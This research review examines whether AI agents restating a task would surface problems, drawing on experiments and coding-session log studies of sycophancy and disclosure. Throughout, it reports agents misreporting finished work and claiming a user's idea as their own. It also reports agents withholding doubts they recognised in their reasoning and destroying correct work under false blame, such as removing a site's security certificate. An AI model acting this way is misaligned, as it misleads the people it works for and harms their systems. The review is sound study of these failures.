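The study was small, and results varied widely between students. It also overstates how much difference an ordinary model's sycophancy would make, because one chatbot was instructed to echo its user and the other got help from a model that had the answers.

In interviews, 71% of the students reported no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. An experienced manager might notice more than a novice, but these ratings suggest that satisfaction with a restatement is a poor sign of its quality.

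In pilot sessions, Bo and colleagues found that the chatbots behaved much alike when students made open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because these gave the sycophantic chatbot little to echo. In the main study they therefore had students write down their own hypotheses first. Asking a question didn't protect students if the question contained the mistake. One test query asked how to fix underfitting (a model too simple for its data) in a program whose model had the opposite fault. Similarly, a manager who asks how to remove the duplicate check safely is assuming that it can be removed safely.

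## Task experiments: problems that models notice and leave unmentioned

Researchers can plant problems in a model's tasks to show what it leaves out. They measure how often the model identifies the problems when asked about them, and how often its ordinary replies mention them. The difference between these two rates is the disclosure gap. If a model identified 90% of the planted problems and mentioned 30%, the gap would be 60 percentage points.

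A disclosure gap doesn't prove that the model held anything back. A model that identifies a contradiction when asked may not have noticed it while working on the task, just as people find a typo more easily once they know the page has one. Either way, the principal isn't told about the contradiction.

### Contradictory requests

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, started with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as emails, travel plans and reviews. They had GPT-4o add requirements about content, wording, length, format and style, and then write others that contradicted them. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. The annotators revised vague conflicts, such as a limit of 150–200 words against an instruction to be "brief". The researchers then added one or more of the contradictory requirements to the end of each request. For instance, one email had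 to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

In the detection test, models answered yes or no to whether a request contained a conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on average, second only to DeepSeek-R1. This is an F1 score, which counts both missed conflicts and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Claude scored 88.5% on five of the nine types of conflict. It would get this score if it found all 100 conflicts of a type but also reported a conflict in 26 of the 100 requests that had none (200 / 226). Its other four scores fit the same 26 false alarms, plus one to five missed conflicts each. So Claude probably found about 99% of the conflicts, but it also tended to report conflicts that weren't there.

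The researchers then gave models the contradictory requests without asking about conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most forthcoming model, alerted the user in 45% of cases: in 36% it asked for clarification, and in 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so. GPT-4o answered without mentioning any conflict in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. GPT-4o also judged these replies, but its labels matched human ones on 98% of a sample of 400, so judging errors can't explain much of the gap.

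The stronger models acknowledged conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32% of replies when there were one or two conflicts and in 64% when there were five or six. When there was only one conflict, models tended to follow whichever requirement came later, so the order of the user's sentences could decide the outcome without the user knowing. A restatement of the task would at least give the user a chance to notice which requirement the model had kept.

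Nobody in these requests holds an opinion that the model could flatter, so the silence isn't obviously sycophancy. It looks more like the complacency that Germani and Spitale describe, in which a model doesn't question a request unless something prompts it to. He and colleagues tested a prompt of that kind, which told models to look for conflicts and ask about them:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asked when there was no conflict, with the prompt |
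| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Without the prompt, none of the four models asked a needless question about a conflict-free request. The prompt made their silence a much more reliable sign that a request was consistent, but it made their questions a less reliable sign of a conflict. If, hypothetically, one request in ten contained a conflict, about 79% of the questions from a prompted GPT-4o would be false alarms, and a manager who got such questions all day would probably stop reading them.

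These models are old, and the contradictions are explicit enough for a careful reader to find without tools. The export case is harder because the request conflicts with a log file that the agent has to open first.

### Contradictory roles

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "disclosure gap". The researchers tested five small and mid-sized models on eight pairs of opposed roles. In one pair, the model had to be both a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, assigned both roles and gave neither priority. For each pair, the researchers asked the model directly whether the roles were compatible, and also gave it 20 ordinary questions.

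Models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of the direct checks but declared one in only 22% of their ordinary replies. Another 36% of ordinary replies mentioned some tension without calling the roles incompatible, and 42% mentioned nothing. Llama 3.1 8B had the widest gap, acknowledging the conflict in nearly every direct check but rarely bringing it up in ordinary replies.

The headline gap of 50 points is between figures measured by different standards. In the direct checks, the model that judged the answers could count "in tension" as an admission, whereas the 22% includes only replies that declared the roles irreconcilable. Counting every reply that mentioned a tension raises the 22% to 58% and shrinks the gap to 14 points. That is probably too small, since even a passing mention counted, so the comparable gap must be between 14 and 50 points. Lee and colleagues also caution that these labels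 depend on which model does the judging.

The set-up also discouraged disclosure. The prompts told models to respond in the first person as the person described, so a model would have had to break character to explain that the role made no sense. An agent restating a task isn't playing a role, so it doesn't have this excuse.

The models' ways of settling the conflict are more worrying for anyone who relies on a restatement's tone. In 45% of replies, the models took one side. Another 30% looked like compromises, but 35% of those favoured one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of apparent compromises favoured the buyer. A restatement that sounds balanced may similarly have dropped half of what the principal asked for.

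### A wrong suggestion in a solvable task

Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the experiments that most closely resemble the nightly export. They took tasks from six benchmarks and added to each task a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user. They left the files and tests unchanged, so an agent that ignored the suggestion could still pass.

For most of the benchmarks, a language model wrote the suggestions. It received the task and the correct answer, and for coding tasks it could also explore the files. It had to propose something that would lead to failure if followed, such as the wrong file to edit or the wrong cause of a bug. Each suggestion had to begin with "I think" and avoid words like "maybe", so it sounds much like the manager's remark about the duplicate check.

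Real bug reports often contain the reporter's own diagnosis, which could clash with the wrong one the researchers planted. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, they therefore replaced any existing diagnosis with the wrong one. To check that the editing itself didn't lower the solve rate, they also split reports apart and reassembled them with the original diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 76.6% of the bugs with reassembled reports, 77.2% with untouched reports, and 68.8% with the wrong diagnosis.

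The table shows how much each model's score changed, relative to its score without the suggestion:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −11.2% | −22.7% | −25.9% | −37.2% | −26.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.9% | −9.2% | −10.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | −16.2% | −16.5% | −30.8% | −20.3% | +2.4% |
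| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | −9.1% | −24.2% | −46.7% | −34.4% | −20.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | −8.7% | −15.9% | −11.2% | −11.6% | −6.3% |
| MCP-Atlas (research with many tools) | −6.0% | −20.6% | −26.2% | −18.0% | −17.8% |

In the worst case, at most two sentences of bad advice reduced the number of command-line tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved from 60 to 32 out of 89. The one improvement was three extra tasks out of 200, which could easily be luck.

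Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest drop on three of the six benchmarks, but comparisons between models are unreliable. On the command-line tasks, each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT 5.5 received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model may well be more easily misled by wrong suggestions in its own style.

Wu and colleagues also report the drop on only the tasks that a model had solved without the suggestion, and say this isolates the effect of the bad advice. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.8's drop on the academic questions is 24.9% instead of 8.7%. The smaller figure is safer because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time even without bad advice. The stricter measure counts those failures but leaves out the tasks that the model failed without the suggestion and then solved by chance with it, which would offset them.

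A lower score is also a poor guide to what the agent would have written in a restatement. When ordered to follow the wrong suggestions exactly, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the software bugs and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 60.6%, because they ran tests and corrected themselves. Such an agent could restate the manager's diagnosis as fact, later discover that it was wrong, and deliver a working export, and the manager would never learn that the restatement they had approved was false.

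### Withheld doubt and absent doubt

Wu and colleagues had a language model read the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent thought, did and wrote, to find out what the agents had noticed. The customer-service benchmark is the most useful here because the agent's reasoning is separate from what it tells the customer. A simulated customer makes a request, such as cancelling a flight, and states a false belief, for example that upgrading to business class will solve everything. The agent has a written policy on what it may do.

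In about 92% of traces, the agent recognised in its reasoning the flaw or the policy that ruled the suggestion out. It never told the customer in 23.0% of those traces for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 30.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Averaged over the three models, the agent recognised the problem but didn't mention it in about 27 conversations in 100, and never recognised it in about 8. On these figures, roughly three quarters of the agents that stayed silent had recognised the problem.

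This is the best evidence that agents withhold doubts they already have, and it is stronger than the direct checks in the other experiments because the doubts appeared without anyone asking about them. But the results cover only three models from one company and depend on the judge's reading of the reasoning. Some of the silences were also harmless. The simulated customer had instructions to drop the idea if the agent ignored it, so an agent could do the right thing and still be counted as not expressing its disagreement. In a restatement, the same silence would leave the manager believing the wrong diagnosis.

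A second analysis of the traces supports the opposite conclusion. The researchers took the cases in which an agent explicitly went along with a wrong suggestion and sorted them by how it did so. Most often, the agent accepted the suggestion as fact with no critical reasoning, which happened in 53.5% of these cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.3% for GPT 5.5. The agent voiced a reservation but complied anyway in 2.1% (GPT 5.5) to 19.0% (Claude Opus 4.8) of cases.

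The two results can both be right. A customer-service agent knows from its policy what isn't allowed, so it can spot a bad suggestion without investigating. But a coding agent has to look for the real cause, and if it accepts the user's explanation instead, it never starts to doubt it. The average number of steps hardly changed when the researchers added wrong suggestions, so agents apparently didn't do much extra checking.

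There is also evidence outside agent tasks that models both miss problems and fail to mention ones they can recognize. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 8,000 queries from non-experts that can contain misconceptions, such as asking how to parse a file with a tool unsuited to it. Even the best models identified at most 63% of the misconceptions, compared with 79–90% for people, which suggests that models often don't notice the problem. But the models overwhelmingly preferred the more helpful reply when they could choose it from a list, even though they failed to write one themselves. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models push back less on a false claim when it appears inside a request for information than when the user asks them to verify it. When they did correct users, they often mixed the correction with so much agreement that it was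 easy to miss.

If the agent in the export case opened the logs before it wrote its restatement, the customer-service traces suggest that it would often, though not usually, leave out what it found. If it didn't open them, it probably accepted the manager's diagnosis without questioning it.

### The user's idea as the agent's own

Some agents presented the planted suggestion as their own idea. In one task about Xarray, a library for scientific data, the user suggested changing a function, and the agent later called that function its "gut feeling" in its reasoning. In another, about the web framework Django, the user blamed the login forms for not cleaning up usernames. The agent later wrote that it had "initially" thought this was a data-cleaning problem in the forms, and did not mention the user.

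An agent can arrive at the same idea independently, so Wu and colleagues also counted matching first-person claims in runs without the suggestion. Adding the suggestion more than doubled the share of these claims in both models tested. Models often write their reasoning as "my first thought" whatever prompted it, so this increase doesn't show that the agents had lost track of where the idea came from.

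A restatement that copied this habit would be worse than one that simply repeated the diagnosis. If the agent wrote "I think the duplicate check is the bottleneck", the manager would count that as a second opinion in favour of the diagnosis, even though the agent hadn't checked it.

### Insistent users and warnings

The customer in the standard version gives up easily. In a harder version, which Wu and colleagues call the pedantic user, the customer keeps asking for the wrong thing until the agent has fully explained why it won't help. The researchers stress that this made performance worse, but most of the drop came from the customer's first mention of the idea. Across three Gemini models and three kinds of customer service, the drop was at most about five percentage points larger than in the standard version, and in one case it was two points smaller.

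Agents voiced disagreement more often with the pedantic customer. The share of recognised problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro left unmentioned fell from 23.0% to 14.5%, but the model's scores got slightly worse. In one conversation, an agent correctly told a customer that the airline couldn't refund a flight that had already landed. The customer asked whether the agent was calling them a liar and demanded a supervisor, and the agent transferred the call.

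Agents did considerably better when told in advance to expect insistence and to explain politely why the customer's idea wouldn't work. Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop shrank from 53.3% to 15.6% on airline tasks and from 26.0% to 4.0% on retail tasks.

The researchers also tried a general warning for ordinary users. It explained the XY problem and told the agent to find the user's real goal and "critically evaluate all user suggestions". For Gemini 3.7 Flash, this removed the drop on command-line tasks and reduced the drop on customer service from 26.5% to 7.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the command-line drop fell from 46.7% to 18.3%, but the drop on software bugs didn't improve (10.9% before, 11.1% after).

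The experiments also tested a warning that quoted the planted suggestion and told the agent to ignore it, as an upper limit on how much a warning could help. This warning nearly eliminated the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash in most cases, and raised their scores on the academic questions above the original level. No real developer could write such a warning, because they would have to know which of the user's ideas is wrong.

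Every suggestion in these tests was bad, so an agent that rejected all advice from users would have done very well. We therefore can't tell from the results how often a warned agent would reject good advice. The false alarms in the experiment by He and colleagues are a reason to worry that it would do so too often. A manager who has worked on the export for years is often right, and an agent that distrusts every suggestion would be tiresome to work with.

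### Agents that abandon correct work

An agent that restates a task candidly also has to stand by that restatement if the principal objects. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In their benchmark, CAVE-BENCH, somebody falsely blames an agent's correct work for a fault. The workspace contains the reasons for the work, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the question, such as those on a supplier's dashboard. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

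Across 365 tasks, agents damaged their own correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax M2.7) of runs. The researchers measured damage by replaying later events, such as attempts to connect to a website, so they did not need a model to judge it.

In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate, even though it had acknowledged that there was no replacement and that removal would disable secure connections. Three other models with the same evidence left the certificate in place and asked the provider to check.

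Stronger models were especially prone to this pattern. Claude Opus 5 damaged its work in only 19.7% of runs, but in about three fifths of those it had first cited the evidence in the work's favour. Weaker models more often just accepted the blame and started "fixing" the work. A model sorted the runs into these categories, and its labels on the use of evidence disagreed with experts' labels in about 12% of audited runs. The pattern's exact frequency is uncertain because that disagreement rate is about as high as the pattern's share of any model's runs, which is at most 11.7%. The certificate case does show that the pattern occurs.

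A manager can't rely on a good restatement alone. An agent might correctly report that the duplicate check takes four minutes and that finance relies on it, then delete the check after the manager says it is obviously the problem. The manager would still have seen the warning before the deletion.

Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards on two of the models. The first was a rule that the agent must have new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The second blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The third applied the same block only when the recent conversation showed signs of a false confession or neglected evidence. Without safeguards, agents damaged their work in 41.9% of runs. The rule reduced this to 13.2%, the general block to 11.9% and the selective block to 10.8%.

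These are large improvements, but the tasks suit the safeguards unusually well. The accusation is always false and the workspace never contains evidence for it, so an agent told to require such evidence has almost been told the answer. The benchmark doesn't test how often the safeguards would stop an agent from correcting a real mistake.

### When nobody asks for a restatement

None of these four experiments had agents restate the task before starting work. They measured what models volunteered while answering or acting, and a model that volunteers nothing may still mention a problem when it has a place to do so. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026), three open models received contradictory instructions from a record of the user's preferences and from a file of company procedures, for example about which server to use. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent disclosed nothing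 about the contradiction. But when agents acted through a tool call, they wrote no text at all 98.8% of the time. An agent that writes nothing hasn't left out the contradiction in particular, and a required restatement would at least give it somewhere to mention one.

That excuse doesn't apply to the writing requests or the customer-service conversations, where the models were already writing to the user. One retail conversation includes something close to a restatement. The customer wanted to change the colour of some T-shirts in a pending order, then said that cancelling the order would solve everything. The agent said it could cancel the order, named the order and the $2,772.44 refund, and got the customer's confirmation before going ahead. Those details were all accurate, but the agent never asked whether the customer still wanted purple T-shirts.

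In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked agents, just before they wrote any code, where they had decided to depart from a stated requirement. Agents passed 43.4% of tasks when asked directly, the same as when they were not asked. They passed 49.6% when the researchers framed the question as a request for advice on improving the task description and then had the agents recheck each choice they had reported.

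## Session logs: restating, asking and misreading in real use

Logs of real sessions can show, up to a point, how often misunderstandings arise in ordinary work. Experiments with planted problems can't, because the researchers decide how many problems to plant. The logs record what users asked for, how the assistant replied and what users complained about afterwards. The studies below counted acknowledgements of requests, questions about them, misreadings and corrections to the result, but didn't look specifically for restatements.

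### Chatbots that acknowledge and users who repair

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of English conversations. WildChat contains chats between OpenAI models and people who shared their data in return for free access. Bing Chat comes from a commercial service that also ran on OpenAI models. MultiWOZ contains conversations between two people, one playing the assistant.

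GPT-4o mini labelled the grounding acts in each turn, including acknowledgements, follow-ups and clarifications. It also labelled repairs, where a user corrects a misunderstanding ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), and reformulations, where a user rephrases a request. Three of the researchers labelled a small sample by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs reasonably well (average F1 of 0.75).

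Chatbots clarified in 2% of their turns, and their users clarified in 6% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely to clarify than people, but they compare assistants with users, who have different jobs in the conversation. The people who played the assistant in the MultiWOZ dataset also clarified in only 2% of turns.

Users' turns differed much more. Repairs and reformulations made up about 23% of them with a chatbot and 7% with a human assistant. The human assistants may have understood more without asking, or their tasks may have been easier. The researchers caution that differences in tasks make the datasets hard to compare directly. A low rate of questions is a problem only if the assistant would have learned something by asking.

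The chatbots also produced too many acknowledgements, which the paper says give a false sense of understanding. These include repeating part of the request. In the earlier study by Shaikh and other colleagues, which also counted such repetition as acknowledgement, acknowledgements increased in one small model after preference training.

However, the study of chat logs doesn't report whether users had to correct the chatbot more or less often after it had acknowledged a request. Finding many acknowledgements and many repairs in the same logs would be consistent either with acknowledgements that told users nothing or with ones that exposed a few mistakes early.

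Misunderstandings tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of conversations began with a repair or something similar, and the chance of another such turn straight afterwards was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Difficult requests could produce both corrections, so this doesn't prove that one misunderstanding causes the next. Some users gave up on the conversation and started again. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions restarted an instruction from the previous half hour.

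Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. Some are clear enough to answer directly, while others call for a question. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly went ahead with 96% of the clear requests but asked the right kind of question in only about 2% of the other cases. The researchers chose the requests that a forecasting model was most confident about, so these are unusually plain cases. The rates also come from models that are now several generations old.

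### Misread requests in coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. They defined misalignment as a breakdown that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes, then checked each against the quoted evidence and discarded almost half, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

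The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. It misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%. (An episode could have more than one label.)

These are shares of complaints rather than of requests. Sessions inside a code editor had about 13 episodes per 100 developer messages. If 28% of those episodes involved misread intent, as in editors overall, developers visibly objected to a misreading about four times per 100 messages. For command-line agents, the same calculation gives about one per 100.

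The researchers traced 44% of the misreadings (roughly 1,900 episodes, or 12% of the total) to requests that left out something important. The exact share is uncertain because causes were hard to judge from a log. The two experts agreed on the cause in 65% of a test sample, and GPT-5.4's labels matched their final labels in 72%.

In one of these episodes, the agent repeated the developer's word but meant something different by it. The developer asked whether a page of trending memes could have pagination. The agent replied, "Yes, let's add pagination to the trending memes page!", and built an infinite scroll. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent said that the existing scroll was pagination, so there was no need to navigate. The agent's list of steps had mentioned making the page "scrollable", so an attentive developer might have caught the mistake, but the agent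 didn't wait for an answer before going ahead.

This doesn't look like sycophancy. The developer had expressed no opinion for the agent to echo, and nothing suggests that the agent had considered page numbers and kept quiet about them. A restatement such as "new memes will load as you scroll down, with no page numbers" would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

Another developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides' proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. If the agent had first written "You want slide 2 in portrait", the developer could have corrected it in a few words.

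Misreporting concerns what an agent says about work it has done, so it is only indirect evidence about restatements. In one case, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but the developer immediately hit an error caused by a missing database column. An agent that describes finished work too favourably might also describe a proposed task too favourably, but these figures don't test that.

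During the study, episodes per message fell, but misreporting and broken instructions made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and completed tasks more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. The mix of agents and users also changed, so the trend can't confirm this explanation.

### How often agents ask

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public record of coding agents at work. Its data comes from open-source developers who use a tool that saves sessions alongside the resulting code. By September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. About 69% of sessions involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the researchers calculated the following rates from those sessions only.

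Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% and pushed back after it finished in about 46%.

The last figure is much less precise than it looks, because a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the pushback, and 21% of its labels on a test set of 100 prompts were wrong. If all the errors went in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%, though they probably cancel out to some extent. Pushback also includes cases where users changed their minds, which no restatement could have prevented.

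The two studies of coding agents share some data. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions, or 28%, from the first release of SWE-chat, which came out in April 2026. If both studies find that developers often have to correct their agents, the overlap in developers and sessions may partly explain the agreement. But almost all the editor sessions came from another source, so the 28% share of misread intent in editors is a nearly independent result.

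Usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) seem to contradict SWE-chat. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, at least on complex tasks. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic's chart shows that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

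Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising. Part of it may come from different definitions of a question. Their example of a clarification is a call to a special tool that presents the user with options. If they counted only such calls, they would have missed questions that Claude typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had Claude classify its own stops, which could include more of these questions. The users and tasks also differ, and Anthropic has an interest in finding that Claude asks questions because it trains Claude to do so.

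What the agent asks about matters more here than how often it asks. In Anthropic's data, Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), obtain credentials or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). Disputing the user's approach isn't listed, but the list is incomplete, and offering a choice can be a polite way of disagreeing. In the export case, Claude could offer "remove the duplicate check" and "speed up the network transfer" as options, but this would help the manager only if Claude also mentioned the four minutes.

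Users usually supply an approach. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that users make around 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and how to approach it. Claude makes around 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. So in most sessions the agent has a user's plan to restate, and the manager who says how to fix the export is fairly typical.

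### Stopping the agent at the plan

Claude Code can write a plan and hand it over for approval before it changes anything. This is the closest thing to a back-brief in these logs. In SWE-chat, plan handovers made up only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls (individual actions such as opening a file), but they were the last tool call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often step in just before the agent starts on the code.

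By a rough estimate from their figures, users may have stopped the agent after about one plan in three. If Claude Code received the same share of users' prompts as it had of sessions, users interrupted it about 7,000 times, and some 1,000 of those interruptions followed a plan, compared with 2,966 handovers in all. The estimate could easily be far off, because some interruptions probably came before the agent had used any tool.

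A rejection rate near a third would mean that these plans contain things users don't expect, since users would have little reason to stop an agent that only repeated their own words. But nobody has categorized what the rejected plans contained. Users might have spotted a misreading, remembered another requirement or disliked a sensible proposal. The accepted plans are even harder to interpret, because they could be correct or repeat the user's own mistake.

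Anthropic mentions its plan mode only as something that might affect how often Claude asks questions, and doesn't report how often users approve plans. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, publishes figures on edits, conversation length and pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). In June 2026, about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 turns or more. We can't tell from this whether the extra turns contained questions, corrections or more work.

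### Misunderstandings that nobody reports

Logs are least informative about the failure that matters most for sycophantic confirmation. If the manager approves the short restatement and the agent removes the duplicate check as ordered, the session appears to end well. The manager might notice the next morning that the export is still slow, and finance might hear about the double billing a month later, but the log may not include either event. Tang and colleagues would find no misalignment, because the agent did as it was told and nobody objected.

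The study's validation step deliberately removed cases like this. About 2,700 of the discarded episodes were claims that the agent had misread the developer's intention where no correction was visible. Discarding them was reasonable, since a model reading a log can easily report a misunderstanding that didn't happen, but it means the study can't be used to estimate how many misreadings go unnoticed. SWE-chat also omits sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely.

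Session logs rarely show the cause of a misreading, even when the misreading itself is visible. The codebook for the 20,574 sessions has categories for vague instructions, acting too soon and forgetting earlier context, but none for deferring to the developer's view. A sycophantic restatement would probably be coded as "cannot determine", which already covers 27% of episodes. To identify one, researchers would need evidence that the agent had a doubt, as in the experiments where agents recognised a customer's mistake and didn't mention it. More than 6,600 SWE-chat sessions include the agent's reasoning, so researchers could look for such doubts in real use.

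### How to code a restatement

To find out whether restatements work, researchers would have to start from requests instead of complaints. They could draw a random sample of tasks, including those that ended without any objection, and record the following for each:

| What to record | Possible codes | The export case, with the short restatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user supplied | Goal only, or also a diagnosis or method | Goal, diagnosis and method |
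| What the agent had read before replying | Nothing relevant, support for the request, or evidence against it | Evidence against it |
| Form of the restatement | None, repeated wording, or a specific reading that could be wrong | Mostly repeated wording |
| Conflicts mentioned | All, some or none | None |
| Chance to respond | Agent waited, or went straight ahead | Agent waited |
| User's response | Accepted, corrected or stopped | Accepted |
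| Whether the agent read the task correctly | Yes, no or unclear | Unclear: one export or all of them? |
| Whether the work met the goal | Yes, partly or no | No, the export is still slow |

The people who classify the restatements shouldn't know how the tasks ended, or they will tend to find warning signs in those that preceded a failure. Other people should judge the outcome from tests and later changes to the code, such as somebody restoring the duplicate check two weeks later.

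Only the user can say what some requests meant, so researchers would need to interview at least some users. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) is a partial model for this. It combines codes for developers' prompts, video of what the developers do, and separate rubrics for how well they understand the process and the solution, because none of these records is enough alone.

Researchers could use these codes to estimate the likelihood ratio of an accepted restatement, by dividing the rate at which users accept correct readings by the rate at which they accept incorrect ones. If users accepted 285 of 300 correct readings and 60 of 100 incorrect ones (invented numbers), the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, which is closer to the echoing agent's ratio in the earlier example than to the candid agent's. Researchers could also calculate the ratio separately for restatements that repeat the user's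 wording and those that give a specific reading, to see whether the form of the restatement matters.

The sample would have to be large. At four visible misreadings per 100 messages, 5,000 messages from editor sessions would yield about 200 misreadings, and only some of those would follow a restatement. Researchers could add cases from plan handovers, where the agent has at least written something before acting, as long as they reported these separately.

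To test for sycophancy, researchers could also look at tasks where the agent had read evidence against the request, and check whether it mentioned that evidence less often when the user had offered a diagnosis. But a lower rate might mean only that the agent had good reason to trust those users. A stronger test, proposed earlier for the export case, is to rerun the request without the diagnosis. Researchers would need several runs of each version to allow for random variation. SWE-chat links sessions to versions of the code, and Baumann and colleagues report that another group has already turned some SWE-chat sessions into tasks that agents can rerun.

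## Tests of remedies: making a restatement independent again

A direct test would give agents the same tasks with and without a required restatement, let people correct the restatements, and count the misreadings that remained in the finished work. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiment let people edit an agent's plan, and its results suggest that approval alone does not reliably catch mistakes.

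### Editing an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each task. About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, and the rest had to accept it. The researchers rated the plans on a scale that went up to 5.

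Editing slightly lowered the plans' average rating, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Most of the fall came from three of the six plans, which started with a perfect 5 and so could only get worse. But people clearly improved only one of the three flawed plans, and they made another worse. In the plan they improved, the agent had combined two actions into one step, which made it miss a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, compared with 10–13% of those who could edit it.

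The researchers also scored how well participants' trust matched each plan's quality, with higher scores for a better match. Groups scored 0.75 to 0.97 on the good plans and 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed ones, as we would expect if most people trusted whatever plan they saw.

The researchers supplied the tasks, so participants weren't comparing the plan with something they wanted themselves. A manager who knows what they meant by "remove the duplicate check" might notice more. The study also had no group that worked without seeing a plan, so it can't show whether seeing one helps.

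Plans may also be a poor place to look for misunderstandings. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 public code repositories and found 85 saved plans, 66 of them in one repository. None of the plans was mainly intended to clarify requirements. They mostly listed steps, files to change and tests to run.

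### Asking for what a summary leaves out

A principal can ask for more than a summary. In the export case, the manager could give the agent a form:

| Field | What a candid agent might write |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Make the nightly export finish sooner |
| My reading of the instruction | Skip the duplicate check in this export only |
| Claims I took from the request | That the check is the bottleneck; the logs put it at four minutes out of three hours |
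| Conflicts | A note says finance relies on the check |
| Strongest objection | Skipping the check could bill customers twice and would save four minutes |
| Not checked | Whether the note is still current |

Nobody seems to have tested a form like this as a whole, but Wu (2026) tested one part of it in *AssumptionMiner*. In Wu's system, a model lists the assumptions behind the code it has written, and the developer confirms or changes them. Something counts as an assumption if the request didn't state it, the code depends on it, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but made the program behave differently. The 180 test tasks averaged 3.8 assumptions each. A combination of open models found them with an F1 score of 0.816, but the best score fell to 0.66 when each entry also had to name the same decision as the reference list.

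Wu's definition excludes anything the request states. It would cover the choice between this export and the shared code, but not the manager's belief about the bottleneck. An agent could therefore fill in a form limited to its own assumptions with sensible entries and still leave the wrong diagnosis unchallenged.

In Wang and Zhang's experiment, a request for advice followed by a recheck worked better than a direct question.

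Required fields also invite filler, because a box labelled "strongest objection" looks unfinished when it is empty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has agents score how much a request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and ask the user if the score reaches a threshold. An agent that finds nothing unclear can honestly enter a zero.

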